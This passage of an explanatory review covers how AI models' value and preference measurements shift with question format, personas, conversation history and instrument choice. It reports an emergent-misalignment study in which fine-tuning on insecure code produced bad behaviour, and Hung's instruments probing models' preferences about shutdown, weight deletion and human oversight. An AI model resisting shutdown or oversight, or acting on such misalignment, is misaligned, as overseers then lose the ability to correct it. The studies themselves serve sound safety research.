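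When answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the average human answers in 15 countries had a standard deviation of 0.114. Both format changes often shifted the models' answers by more than that. The benchmark is fairly small, about a third of one step on a four-point scale, because averaging within each country evens out differences between people. The published formula may understate the shifts, though, because it multiplies each version's average by that version's share of the answers before subtracting. With equal numbers of answers, it gives only half the difference between the averages.

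Reversing the scale changed both the position and the number of each answer, so the experiment can't show which caused the shift. A single yes-or-no reversal similarly can't separate the effect of a word from that of its position. A change in either position or numbering could make an unchanged model appear to have moved from one country's typical opinions to another's.

Khan and colleagues found that the number of options also affects models' answers. They had the models rate pairs of job application letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. The ratings differed significantly between four-, five- and six-point scales for five of the six cultural dimensions.

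### Why a decided model can look unbiased

Format effects are largest when a model is close to undecided, as with the rewordings of Reddit posts. Huang described this with a logistic curve, which rises smoothly from 0% to 100%. The study first estimated the model's stance on each dilemma, *θ*, from numerical ratings. The probability of endorsing the action is then

*p*₊ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*θ* + *m*) / *s*)]

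*p*₋ = 1 / [1 + exp(−(*θ* − *m*) / *s*)]

The framing offset, *m*, is how far the question's form pushes the model, in the same units as its stance. The other number, *s*, describes how gradually the model's answers change as its stance moves from opposition to support. The larger *s* is, the wider the range of stances over which the model divides its answers.

The table compares two invented models with the same pull towards "no" (*m* = −0.2). The first has an *s* of 0.2, and the second is more decisive, with an *s* of 0.05.

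| Stance *θ* | First model endorses: "approve" form | First model endorses: "oppose" form | First model's bias | Decisive model's bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 73% | −0.46 | −0.96 |
| 0.4 | 73% | 95% | −0.22 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 99% | −0.04 | almost 0 |

Both models show almost no visible bias on dilemmas with a stance of 0.8, although the form's underlying effect is as strong as before. The decisive model shows almost none even at 0.4, but it has the largest bias in the table at a stance of 0.

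This can badly distort a measurement of drift, because the same change in a model can look like a complete reversal in one form of the question and almost no change in the other. Suppose further training moved the decisive model's stance on a dilemma from 0.4 to 0. Its support for the action would fall from 98% to 2% in the "approve" form, but only from almost 100% to 98% in the "oppose" form.

Among the real models, a small average bias could reflect either a small offset or firm views that hid a larger one. With reasoning off, GPT-5.4 mini was undecided so often that a large offset would have been easy to see, but its estimated offset for the word "yes" was only −0.03 (95% interval −0.12 to 0.09). Gemini 3 Flash was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, and the fitted curve suggests that its firm views on the others were hiding a substantial pull towards "no". Claude Opus 5 at maximum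 reasoning effort was so decisive (*s* = 0.03) that the data couldn't narrow down its offset.

Decisiveness depends on more than temperature. All the models ran at temperature 1, but their values of *s* ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. In two downloadable models, turning on reasoning cut *s* by about half at the same temperature.

Huang also tested whether the curve could predict results on new dilemmas. Before reading the new yes-or-no answers, Huang used Haiku 4.5's original results and its ratings of ten new dilemmas to predict an average word bias of −0.44 and an average position bias of −0.37. The observed values were −0.49 and −0.32. Predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of only 0.20 and 0.39. Assuming that the average position bias would stay the same worked better than the curve. The curve helps explain why bias depends on the choice of dilemmas, but it isn't accurate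 enough to correct answers to individual dilemmas.

### What reasoning changes

Reasoning before answering reduced the largest biases. The yes-or-no bias shrank by 0.70 for Sonnet 4.5, 0.31 for Haiku 4.5 and 0.28 for Opus 5. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's position effect almost disappeared, but its word effect remained.

Luna's yes-or-no bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 at all three effort levels, while its tendency to affirm fell from +0.42 to +0.22. A researcher who checked only the yes-or-no bias would have missed this improvement. GPT-5.4 mini's bias rose from +0.01 to +0.19 at low effort, then fell to +0.11 at high effort.

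Like Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Luna often skipped reasoning at the low setting, Sonnet 5 in 99.1% of calls and Luna in 60.5%.

### How to remove the biases

The most direct remedy is to ask every question in balanced forms and average the answers. Other approaches avoid yes-or-no answers altogether.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Print the options in both orders | Pull towards the first or last option | Pulls towards a word, a label or affirming |
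| Also swap the meanings of the labels | Pull towards a label | Pull towards affirming |
| Also reverse the question | Most of the pull towards a word or affirming | Some distortion when the bias is strong |
| Ask for ratings of both actions | Pulls towards "yes", "no" or a letter | Effects of wording and scale direction |
| Ask for a decision in free text | Pulls towards printed answers and their positions | Effects of the question's wording, and errors in classifying replies |

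Averaging over both option orders is easy, but it would not change Sonnet 4.5's word effect of −0.70. Correcting for that effect also requires reversing the question.

Even then, the average can be slightly off. The first invented model in the table above has a stance of 0.4 and would endorse the action 88% of the time without bias. With the bias, it endorses the action 73% of the time in one form and 95% in the other, for an average of 84%. An update that removed the bias without changing the stance would therefore raise the balanced score by four points. Researchers should record *b* as well as *z*, especially since format biases can change over time, as Sonnet 4.6's did between June and August.

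Ratings did much better than yes-or-no questions in Huang's study. The 24 rating forms combined two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100), three wordings, two scale directions and the two actions. The stance was one action's average rating minus the other's, so any general tendency to give high ratings cancelled out.

The typical spread between rating forms was 0.10 to 0.21 on the scale from −1 to +1, depending on the configuration. This spread can fairly be compared with *b*, because the two yes-or-no forms lie *b* above and below their average. Sonnet 4.5's yes-or-no bias of 0.91 is more than four times the largest of these spreads.

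Repeating a rating question does little to reduce this spread. In the median configuration, about 90% of the variation between forms came from real differences between them and 10% from chance. Wording was the largest source of form variation, while using a 0 to 100 scale instead of 0 to 10 made little difference. A researcher with a fixed budget would therefore do better to add wordings than to repeat the same one. Ratings also don't suit every model, as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite sometimes discussed assisted suicide at length but declined to give it a numerical rating.

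Huang removed the printed answers completely by asking models to state in their own words what they would do, without using yes, no or a letter. A second model then classified each reply as choosing one action, choosing the other, or making no clear commitment. In 97.5% of 23,035 replies, classifiers from two companies both found a clear choice and always agreed on which action it was. Reversing the order of the categories in the classifier's prompt didn't change any of these choices.

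Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's classifier was much less reliable than Huang's, but it had to sort open-ended replies into five verdicts about blame. Huang's prompt required a choice between two actions, which is far easier to recognise. When Huang checked 120 difficult replies by hand, almost all the remaining disagreements were about whether the model had chosen an action at all.

Free-text decisions and ratings gave similar results for a model, with a median correlation of 0.87 across the dilemmas, but that is too low to switch between them halfway through a study of drift. Replacing the classifier that scores the free-text replies could also change the scores, unless the researcher saved the original replies and runs the same classifier over the old and new ones.

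## Personas and earlier conversation

A language model will answer the same questionnaire differently with no persona, as Gandalf, or as a Himalayan tour guide. Persona framing changes who is answering, unlike the retellings by van Nuenen and Sachdeva, which changed the story's narrator. If one model can produce many sets of answers, it isn't obvious whose values a questionnaire records.

It helps to separate three measurements: whether a persona's answers repeat when the model plays the same character again, how much answers differ between personas, and whether personas rank in the same order after different conversations. If the order holds, a character who scores highest on benevolence after a chat about chess also does so after a joke. A model can do well on one measurement and badly on another. If it answered 3 to every question, its answers would repeat perfectly but would not differ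 between personas.

### Robustness and susceptibility

Costa and colleagues measured how much the answers of 15 models from 2024 and 2025 varied when a question was repeated and when the persona changed. Each model rated the 30 scored items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire ten times as each of 100 personas, at a temperature of 0.1, which took 30,000 requests per model. The personas were short descriptions, such as a senior tour guide who specializes in Himalayan flora.

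For persona *p* and item *q*, let *μ*(*p*, *q*) be the mean of the ten ratings and *σ*(*p*, *q*) their standard deviation. Moral robustness, *R*, is the inverse of the average spread within a persona:

*R* = 1 / [average of *σ*(*p*, *q*) over all personas and items]

Moral susceptibility, *S*, is the average spread between personas. For each item, the researchers took the standard deviation of the 100 persona means, *τ*(*q*), and then averaged over the items:

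*S* = average of *τ*(*q*) over the 30 items

*S* is in points on the 0 to 5 scale, and 1 divided by *R* gives the spread within a persona in the same points.

| Model | Robustness *R* | Spread within a persona (1/*R*) | Spread between personas (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 108 | 0.01 | 0.75 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28 | 0.04 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 | 0.07 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 13 | 0.08 | 0.66 |
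| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 0.10 | 1.04 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 4.6 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| Grok 4 | 3.3 | 0.30 | 0.77 |

A set of ten ratings with nine 4s and one 3 has a standard deviation of 0.32. Sonnet 4.5 would get its average of 0.01 if about 3% of its sets had one rating that differed by a point and the rest were unanimous. Grok 4 would get its average of 0.30 if nearly all of its sets had one such rating.

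In all 15 models, changing the persona moved the ratings more than repeating the question did, about 2 times as much for DeepSeek V3 and about 80 times as much for Sonnet 4.5. Some personas had much larger effects than average. Ratings for Purity/Sanctity averaged 1.95 across the models with no persona, 4.40 under one persona and 1.02 under another.

The robustness figures apply only to a temperature of 0.1, because *R* grows without limit as the temperature approaches 0. Costa and colleagues could calculate *R* at other temperatures only for the five OpenAI models, whose ranking stayed the same between 0.3 and 1.3. Susceptibility changed much less with temperature than *R* did.

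### Which stage of training is responsible

Developers first train a model to predict a huge body of text (pre-training) and then turn it into an assistant (post-training). Costa and colleagues concluded that post-training mainly determines robustness and pre-training mainly determines susceptibility. They concluded this because robustness varied greatly between companies, whose post-training differs, while susceptibility varied little.

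Part of that contrast arises because *R* is a reciprocal, which exaggerates differences between models whose spread is close to zero. In points on the rating scale, the models differ about equally in their spread within a persona and their spread between personas, with standard deviations across the 15 models of about 0.11 and 0.10.

The company that made a model explains 96% of the variation in the logarithm of *R*. But models from one company usually share training text, design and serving software as well as post-training, so this doesn't show that post-training is the cause. For susceptibility, the company explains 54%, which wasn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.137). Sorting the 15 models into six groups of the same sizes at random would explain 36% on average, so there are too few data to show whether companies differ. All the models also played the same 100 characters, which could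 make their susceptibility similar however they were trained.

Comparing a model before and after further training is a better test. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) fine-tuned four models on code with security flaws, training known to cause bad behaviour on unrelated prompts. Susceptibility rose by between 37% and 112% and robustness fell by between 66% and 88%, so later training can change both. With other harmful datasets and gentler training settings, susceptibility rose by only 4% to 16%, so susceptibility may still be fairly stable under ordinary post-training.

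Robustness also fell by 60% on average in the control models, which were fine-tuned on secure code, so the spread within a persona grew to about 2.5 times its former size. This result matters more for anyone planning repeated measurements, because a researcher who measured the noise before a harmless update and assumed it stayed the same could mistake the extra noise for drift.

The role of pre-training has some direct support. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of three downloadable models playing 275 roles, then looked for the main directions in which the roles differed. One of the models, Gemma 2 27B, is also available without post-training, and the main directions were nearly identical in both versions. The model seems to have learned to tell characters apart before it was trained as an assistant, although this doesn't show how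 much its questionnaire answers would have differed between characters.

### How closely a persona repeats

Newer models also answer other questionnaires consistently when given a persona. In *Stable Personas* (2026), Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues gave seven models a self-report scale for symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), scored from 0 to 36. The personas had low, moderate or high levels of symptoms, and the researchers ran each combination of model, persona and prompt 50 times. The persona accounted for 92.3% of the variation in scores, and differences between repeated runs of the same combination accounted for most of the rest.

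The 92.3% is high partly because the personas were so far apart. The prompts described the same symptoms that the scale measures, and the three personas' average scores were 1.2, 18.5 and 29.0 points.

The analysis also attributed only 0.5% of the variation to the wording of the persona prompt, but wording had a large effect on the moderate persona. That persona averaged 21.1 points when the prompt described symptoms in words such as "often" and 15.1 when it rated them on a seven-point scale. The difference for the high persona was smaller and in the opposite direction. Averaging over personas hides such effects, just as averaging over hundreds of forms did in the early personality studies. The wording of a persona description therefore needs to be identical in every reading.

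Scores with no persona had a standard deviation of 4.45 points, higher than with any persona. Much of this variation came from differences between models, and leaving out the persona gives a steady baseline for only some of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5's scores with no persona had a standard deviation of only 0.88, about the same as with a persona, while DeepSeek V3.2's had a standard deviation of 6.28.

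Models answering as personas can repeat their answers more consistently than people would. *Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) describes a test in which an open OpenAI model answered as 200 personas on three occasions at a temperature of 1. Agreement between occasions was about 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Each persona's scores varied only 34% to 38% as much as the study's statistical model of the questionnaire predicted.

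*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) matched simulated respondents one to one with 14,000 real participants in a European survey. People who share an age, job and country still disagree, but the model tended to give the answer it treated as typical of the profile. Personas may therefore have high test-retest reliability because the model repeats that typical answer each time.

### Changing the topic of conversation

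Kovač and colleagues tested whether the order among personas stays the same when the conversation changes. They gave 21 models, all now obsolete, the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire after short simulated conversations about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess. A second copy of the model played the user. The models played 60 characters from Tolkien's books in one set of tests and 50 real people in another.

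The researchers calculated rank-order stability for the personas and within-person (ipsative) stability in separate tests with no persona. They averaged both measures over pairs of topics.

| Model | Rank-order, Tolkien characters | Rank-order, real people | Within-person, no persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 72B | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.73 |

Mixtral scored highest in every column. GPT-3.5's rank-order stability for Tolkien characters was only 0.15 to 0.20, depending on the version. Even Mixtral's rank-order correlations were lower than those of people retested after several years.

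Some of this instability comes from sampling noise rather than the topic. The published correlations compare different conversations, and noise would lower them even if the topic had no effect. If repeating the questionnaire after the same conversation gave a correlation of 0.60, for example, Mixtral's 0.43 would imply a correlation of 0.43 / 0.60, or about 0.72, between error-free scores. Measuring the same-conversation correlation would show how large the correction should be.

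Longer conversations reduced Mixtral's rank-order stability for the Tolkien characters from 0.42 after 3 messages to 0.16 after 43, but within-person stability stayed high. Kovač and colleagues found that the characters had drifted towards a similar set of values, which explains both results. As the characters become more alike, noise can easily change their order, while each character's own ranking of values stays much the same from topic to topic.

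Either figure alone could therefore mislead a researcher tracking drift. Recording the persona averages and the spread between them would show what had happened.

### Longer conversations with newer models

Questionnaire answers seem to be more stable in newer models. In a second experiment, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had their models talk for 18 turns with a neutral partner and repeated the ADHD scale at turns 6, 12 and 18. The average self-reported score changed by no more than 0.2 points for any persona.

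The personas' behaviour changed more. Three language models rated the conversations without seeing the persona instructions, and their ratings of the high persona fell by 3.5 points between turns 6 and 18. The fall was largest for GPT-5.1 (5.5 points) and smallest for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.6 points). The persona description was still in the conversation, so a model could use it to fill in the questionnaire even after its replies had stopped sounding like the character. A researcher who repeated only the questionnaire would have missed the change.

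These results conflict less with those of Kovač and colleagues than they seem to. The ADHD prompts spelled out the symptoms, and the personas were at least 10 points apart, so their order could hardly change. The Tolkien prompts gave little more than a name, so the model had to infer the character's values.

Self-reports can also drift in a neutral conversation. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) reports that scores on an eating disorder questionnaire rose over nine exchanges in four of five models. The rise was clinically small and occurred mostly on questions about restricting food, where scores went up by 0.21 to 0.74 points.

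A group of personas can misrepresent a population even if few of them drift. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), personas with assigned values took part in a series of simulated conversations. By the stricter of two scoring rules, only 1.9% of GPT-4o's personas and 6.4% of those played by a small Gemma model moved away from their early positions, yet the distribution of values in the simulated society was distorted. The measure may understate drift because it compares the first two conversations with a full history that includes those two.

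The kind of conversation matters as well as its length. Lu and colleagues found that coding and practical questions kept models close to their usual assistant character, while emotional disclosures and demands that a model reflect on its own workings moved them away from it. A values questionnaire could therefore give different results after an hour of debugging than after an hour of discussing whether the model is conscious.

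### Debates, reading and earlier answers

Some conversations change a model's answers because they contain arguments. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), Geng, Chen and colleagues had models choose between two positions, then debate, read or do research, and then choose again. The debates and persuasion attempts covered moral dilemmas and requests that raised safety concerns. The reading and research tasks used 51 political questions.

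| Model | Answers changed after debate | After persuasion | After reading | After web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 13.5% | 1.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9% | 27.2% | 18.4% | 10.6% |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2% | 10.8% |

The percentages include any changes that would have happened by chance. For GPT-5 on the political questions, chance can't have contributed much, because only 1.7% of answers changed after research. The debates are harder to interpret because the researchers chose safety requests on which two models had disagreed, which probably favours close cases, and told each debater which side to take. A model that later gives the answer it just defended may still be playing the role it was assigned.

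Changing an answer after hearing a good argument may also be reasonable. But when measuring drift, where the change is stored matters more than what caused it. The debate did not change GPT-5's weights, and the new answers depended on text that a new conversation would not include. An assistant with memory could bring such text into later conversations, so its answers might change for one user and not for another.

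Earlier questionnaire answers affect later ones too. In *CAPE*, Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) gave seven older models two versions of a 120-item personality test, one with each item in a new conversation and one with all previous questions and answers visible. They ran each version three times with the options in different orders. GPT-3.5 gave the same score in all three runs on 12% of items when each was in a new conversation, and on 59% when the previous questions and answers were visible.

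The model followed the visible answers as examples, which made its responses more consistent but also shifted its personality scores. Researchers therefore shouldn't change the order of the items between readings, or switch from presenting them separately, as Costa and colleagues did, to presenting them in a single batch, as Rozen and colleagues did.

### Who the respondent is

One view is that the respondent is the default assistant, the character a model plays unless asked to play another, and that personas interfere with measuring it. Companies train this character deliberately, and it is the one most users meet. Lu and colleagues found that it sits at one end of the main direction separating the roles, close to consultant and reviewer and far from ghost and bard. *PTCBENCH* (2026) reports that personality scores with no persona varied very little over five trials.

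*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) compared models' preferences in settings such as school, Reddit and news, and found that the ranking of models on a trait changed with the setting. Agreement between settings averaged 0.66, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). An empty prompt isn't neutral either, because with no setting the models reasoned in a formal, essay-like style similar to the one they used for school. Lu and colleagues conclude that post-training ties models only loosely to the assistant character.

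On the other view, a model is a population of possible respondents, so assigning it a single set of values is a category mistake. *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives* (2023), an earlier paper by Kovač and others, takes this position. Wang and colleagues similarly describe a model's personality as a distribution. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) summarizes a related argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in from many conflicting examples in its training text.

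Rozen and colleagues gave six models a value questionnaire 300 times with each of five prompts and checked whether the nineteen values correlated with each other as they do in people. They turned each set of correlations into a map and measured its distance from a map based on 53,472 people, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The plain questionnaire gave distances of 0.42 to 0.92. Telling the model to answer as a person with a particular priority, such as obeying all rules and laws, reduced the distances to between 0.10 and 0.23. Prompts with names, demographic details or short biographies mostly fell in between.

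When a prompt named a priority, the model also rated neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle high and opposing ones low, although the prompt had mentioned neither. Rozen and colleagues concluded that models can't be treated as individuals with coherent values, but can simulate a population of such individuals.

The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The human pattern comes from differences between people, some of whom care more about tradition and others more about novelty. If one person answered the same questions 300 times, the answers would vary mostly because of measurement error, so there would be no reason to expect the same pattern. The pattern's absence under the plain prompt therefore doesn't show that the default assistant is incoherent.

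A problem with the population view is that nobody knows which population of personas to sample. Any list of 100 personas is a researcher's choice, and another list would give a different average and spread. When the model answers as a tour guide, its answers may also reflect what it has learned about tour guides more than anything it favours. If it rates loyalty differently in that role after an update, the update may have changed its idea of tour guides rather than what it favours.

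The two views require different things to stay the same in a repeated measurement:

| | Default assistant as respondent | Model as a population |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fixed | The system prompt, an empty conversation, and memory switched off | The exact personas and conversations, and the weight of each in the average |
| Compare | One set of scores at each date | Each persona's average, the spread between personas and the spread within them |
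| Treat the effect of a persona as | Error | Part of the result |

A company monitoring its own chatbot may want to count the system prompt as part of the respondent, since customers always use the model with it. In that case, a new system prompt that changes the scores has changed the product's values, even though the model is the same.

Testing a model both with and without personas can help explain a change in its scores. Costa and Vicente distinguish between training that shifts the assistant towards a different character and training that damages a model's ability to keep characters apart. If the default scores change but the persona scores don't, a shift in the assistant's character is the more likely explanation. If the personas' answers also become more extreme and less repeatable, as they did after training on insecure code, damage to the model's ability to keep characters apart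 is at least part of the cause.

Kovač and colleagues let the models generate their own conversations before testing them. An updated model would write different conversations, and its scores could change because of the new text. Saving the conversations from the first test and replaying them word for word avoids this, though the updated model then has to continue from replies its predecessor wrote.

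## How much of a score belongs to the model and how much to the instrument

Chance, wording, option order and personas can all change a score, and most of the studies so far measured these effects one at a time. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for tests of people, measures them together. It takes the single error term of classical test theory, which covers everything except the true score, and divides it by cause.

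### Dividing the error by cause

Researchers first choose an object of measurement, which here is the model, and the conditions they want to vary, such as wordings, instruments or repetitions. They call these conditions facets. Suppose twenty models rate the same item in several wordings, and each model answers each wording several times. Every rating is then a sum of five parts:

rating = overall average + model + wording + model × wording + residual

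The model part is how far a model's average rating across all wordings lies above or below the overall average. The wording part is a shift that all the models share, as when a stronger claim lowers every model's agreement. The model × wording part, or interaction, is a shift that differs between models, as when a new wording raises one model's rating and lowers another's. The residual is the variation among one model's answers to the same prompt.

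The variance of each part of a score is called its variance component. The spread of a model's repeated answers to the same wording gives the residual component, or noise. If the model's averages for different wordings vary more than this noise can explain, the excess comes from the wording. Comparing models shows how much of that excess they share. In small studies the calculation can produce a negative variance, which researchers report as zero.

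The generalizability coefficient is the share of the variation in averaged scores that comes from real differences between models. If *M* is the model component, *I* the interaction and *N* the residual noise, and each model gives *r* answers to each of *w* wordings, then

coefficient = *M* / [*M* + *I* / *w* + *N* / (*w* × *r*)]

Using more wordings reduces both the error from wording and the noise, but repeating the same wording reduces only the noise. In the invented models from earlier, true scores had a standard deviation of 0.5 points (*M* = 0.25), rewording shifted each model's score by about 0.25 points (*I* = 0.0625), and single answers had a standard deviation of 0.6 points (*N* = 0.36).

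| Design | Answers per model | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, asked once | 1 | 0.37 |
| One wording, asked 10 times | 10 | 0.72 |
| One wording, asked 1,000 times | 1,000 | 0.80 |
| Ten wordings, each asked once | 10 | 0.86 |
| Ten wordings, each asked 100 times | 1,000 | 0.97 |

Ten answers, one to each of ten wordings of a question, give a more accurate score than a thousand answers to a single wording. Repeating one wording a thousand times removes almost all the noise, but the error due to the wording stays at 0.0625.

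*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) examines probes, which read information from a model's internal activity, in real models. Only 0.8% of the variance in the reported score came from the model. Adding test items without limit would raise the coefficient only to 0.021, while adding new versions of the text around each item would raise it to 0.541.

The same method covers the older kinds of reliability. *Beyond classical metrics* distinguishes one coefficient for agreement between forms, one for agreement over time, and one that includes both sources of error.

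### What counts as error

The coefficient above leaves out the shift that all the models share, because it doesn't affect the differences between them. But that shift matters to a company that used one wording in March and another in June. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) reports one coefficient based on relative error, like the one above, and another based on absolute error, which includes shared shifts. If the shared shift has a variance of 0.04 in the invented example, the coefficient for one wording asked a thousand times falls from 0.80 to 0.71.

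Researchers must also decide whether to treat a facet such as wording as random, if they want their conclusion to hold for wordings they didn't test, or as fixed, if they care only about the ones they used. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* stresses that the coefficient depends on this choice. With one wording asked ten times, the invented models have a coefficient of 0.72 if wording is random. If wording is fixed, the interaction counts as part of the signal, and the coefficient rises to (0.25 + 0.0625) / (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.036), or 0.90.

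Both figures are correct, but 0.90 applies only to how the models answer that wording. That may be enough for detecting drift, since the same wording can be used for every measurement.

### Five ways to ask about the same preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, applied generalizability theory to research on AI models' preferences. Earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, reported that larger models have coherent preferences, while Mikaelson and colleagues found them in only 10.4% of the model-category combinations they tested. The studies used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference caused the conflict. Hung kept the models and outcomes the same and varied the instrument.

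The 15 outcomes included shutdown, losing memory between conversations, human oversight and repetitive work. Hung put them to eight models, among them Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, using five instruments:

| Instrument | What the model has to do | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Pick the better of two described states of the world | A value fitted to many choices |
| Numerical ramp | Collect points while an attached cost, given in numbers, increases | The level at which it gives up the points |
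| Verbal ramp | The same, with the cost described in words | The level at which it gives up the points |
| Exchange rate | State how much of one outcome is worth another | The logarithm of the rate |
| Self-prediction | Predict its own choice between two states | A value fitted to many predictions |

Hung repeated everything five times at temperature 1, with reasoning on, for 11,400 scored requests in total. Hung measured each model's profile, meaning how it ranks the 15 outcomes. The main analysis needed a complete set of scores, so it covered only five of the models.

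| Source of variation | Variance component | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome: all models and instruments favour some outcomes | 0.188 | 17.9% |
| Model × outcome: a model's own preferences, shared by all instruments | 0.028 | 2.7% |
| Instrument × outcome: an instrument favours some outcomes in all models | 0.312 | 29.7% |
| Model × instrument × outcome: preferences a model shows only on one instrument | 0.196 | 18.6% |
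| Differences between repeats | 0.328 | 31.1% |

Of these components, the model × outcome component (0.028) and the three-way component (0.196) distinguish one model's profile from another's, but only the first would persist if the instrument changed. The share that depends on the instrument is therefore 0.196 / (0.196 + 0.028), or 87.6% using unrounded values, which leaves 12.4% for the model alone.

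The 87.6% is a share of the differences between models, which make up only about a fifth of the total variance. Noise alone would also put this figure above zero, because noisy scores look like disagreement between instruments. Hung simulated 200 studies in which all five instruments measured the same preferences, and the calculation still attributed an average of 27.8% to the instrument. The highest simulated figure was 44.2%, so the real result is well above the range that noise would explain.

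Only closely related instruments produced similar profiles. Averaged over the eight models, the profiles from forced choice and self-prediction correlated at 0.99, and those from the two ramps correlated at 0.86. The correlation between forced choice and the numerical ramp was 0.01.

When outcomes were analysed separately, some had much higher coefficients than the average. With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient was 0.89 for human oversight, 0.77 for acceptance of criticism, and 0.75 for the properties of a successor model. The estimate was zero for weight deletion, reduced computing power, memory between conversations and leaving a distressing conversation. The instruments couldn't reliably distinguish one model from another on those four outcomes, which doesn't mean the models were indifferent to them. Anyone building a reference set could run a similar pilot, keep the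 items with reliable scores, and check them again on new data, since the best few of 15 will have scored well partly by luck.

### Why it would take 38 instruments

With five instruments and five repeats, the coefficient for a whole profile was 0.348. This means that signal made up 34.8% of the variance in the averaged profiles and error made up 65.2%, an error-to-signal ratio of 0.652 / 0.348, or about 1.87. Averaging over five instruments had already divided the error by five, so the ratio for one instrument is 5 × 1.87, or about 9.4. With *n* instruments, each repeated five times, the coefficient is

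coefficient = 1 / (1 + 9.4 / *n*)

A reliability of 0.80 requires the error to be a quarter of the signal, so *n* must be 4 × 9.4, or about 38. Researchers call this kind of projection a decision study because it uses measured components to compare untried designs.

| Instruments | 1 repeat | 5 repeats | 10 repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
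| 40 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.83 |

With five instruments, doubling the repeats from five to ten raises the coefficient by only 0.03, while doubling the number of instruments raises it by 0.17. Repeating a single instrument any number of times would not raise the coefficient above 0.12, because the three-way component would remain.

### Reasons for caution about the 87.6%

The main analysis covered five models, which were versions of GPT, Gemini, GLM, Kimi and DeepSeek. It excluded Claude, Llama and Hermes because too many of their answers were missing or unusable. Claude refused 18.4% of requests, and every usable exchange rate it gave was exactly zero. Hermes often reached the length limit. The result may not apply to models that tend to refuse such questions.

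The five scores also had different units, so Hung standardized each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. This removes any general difference between models, so the analysis couldn't show whether one model accepted every outcome more readily than another. Standardizing also magnifies tiny differences. Gemini gave an exchange rate of zero 96% of the time, so its standardized profile on that instrument depends on a few exceptions. However, leaving out any one instrument still gave an instrument share between 81% and 93%, so the exchange rate isn't responsible for the main result.

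A harder problem is that the instruments may measure different things. The ramp prompt includes an instruction to collect as many points as possible, so a model might accept a serious downside just to follow it. Forced choice has no such instruction. If the two instruments measure different preferences, their disagreement isn't error, and averaging 38 instruments would produce a precise score for a mixture of preferences. The projection also assumes that new instruments would differ from each other as much as the existing ones do, on average, so adding 33 close variants of forced choice would help much less.

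The coefficient is also low partly because the models were similar. The five profiles correlated with one another at between 0.62 and 0.95, which leaves little variation for any instrument to detect. Reliability was low for the successive versions of one model in the earlier example for the same reason.

The 87.6% matters for measuring drift mainly when the instrument changes between readings. If a researcher uses the same instrument in March and June, the preferences a model shows only on that instrument affect both readings and cancel out in the difference. An update could still change how the model reacts to the format, as seems to have happened with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and option order, so a change on forced choice might not also appear on a ramp.

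### When wording hardly matters

Messing used the same theory under the name "total evaluation error" and found that wording contributed very little. One of his tests used AILuminate, a safety benchmark in which language models judge whether another model's answers are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the error in the average safety score, and disagreements between judges about particular items accounted for another 16.7%. Prompt wording by itself contributed less than 0.5%.

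This doesn't contradict Hung's result, because Messing reworded the judges' instructions and kept the answers they judged the same. The test therefore couldn't show how rewording a question would have changed the answers. Wording also accounted for more of the error than the 0.5%, since another 12.4% came from prompts that affected each judge differently. This would matter to anyone using a single judge.

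The percentages also can't be compared directly, because they are shares of different quantities. Messing divided up the error in an average over 141 items, after averaging had removed most of the noise. Hung's 87.6% is a share of the variance that distinguishes models in individual scores, before any averaging.

Messing's analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test that needs no judge, showed a third pattern. Differences between items accounted for about 80% of the error and prompt wording for 2.7%. But Messing had excluded a fifth prompt that didn't ask for a letter, which led to many cut-off answers. Including that prompt and counting its cut-off answers as wrong would have raised the prompt share to 70%, so the result depended heavily on whether that prompt counted as an equivalent form.

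*Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) also reports that prompts contributed little, but it measures the scored items and treats the language model as part of the instrument. Similarly, *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* measures people, using a model to rate their symptoms. Both studies count differences between models as error, whereas Hung treats them as the signal.

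Prompts mattered much more in a study that used a real values questionnaire. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, gave 12 models, most of them small or old, ten questions from an international values survey. They asked each question with 30 different system prompts, which varied in tone and in phrases such as "an average human being". They also ran one prompt ten times, then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model and question:

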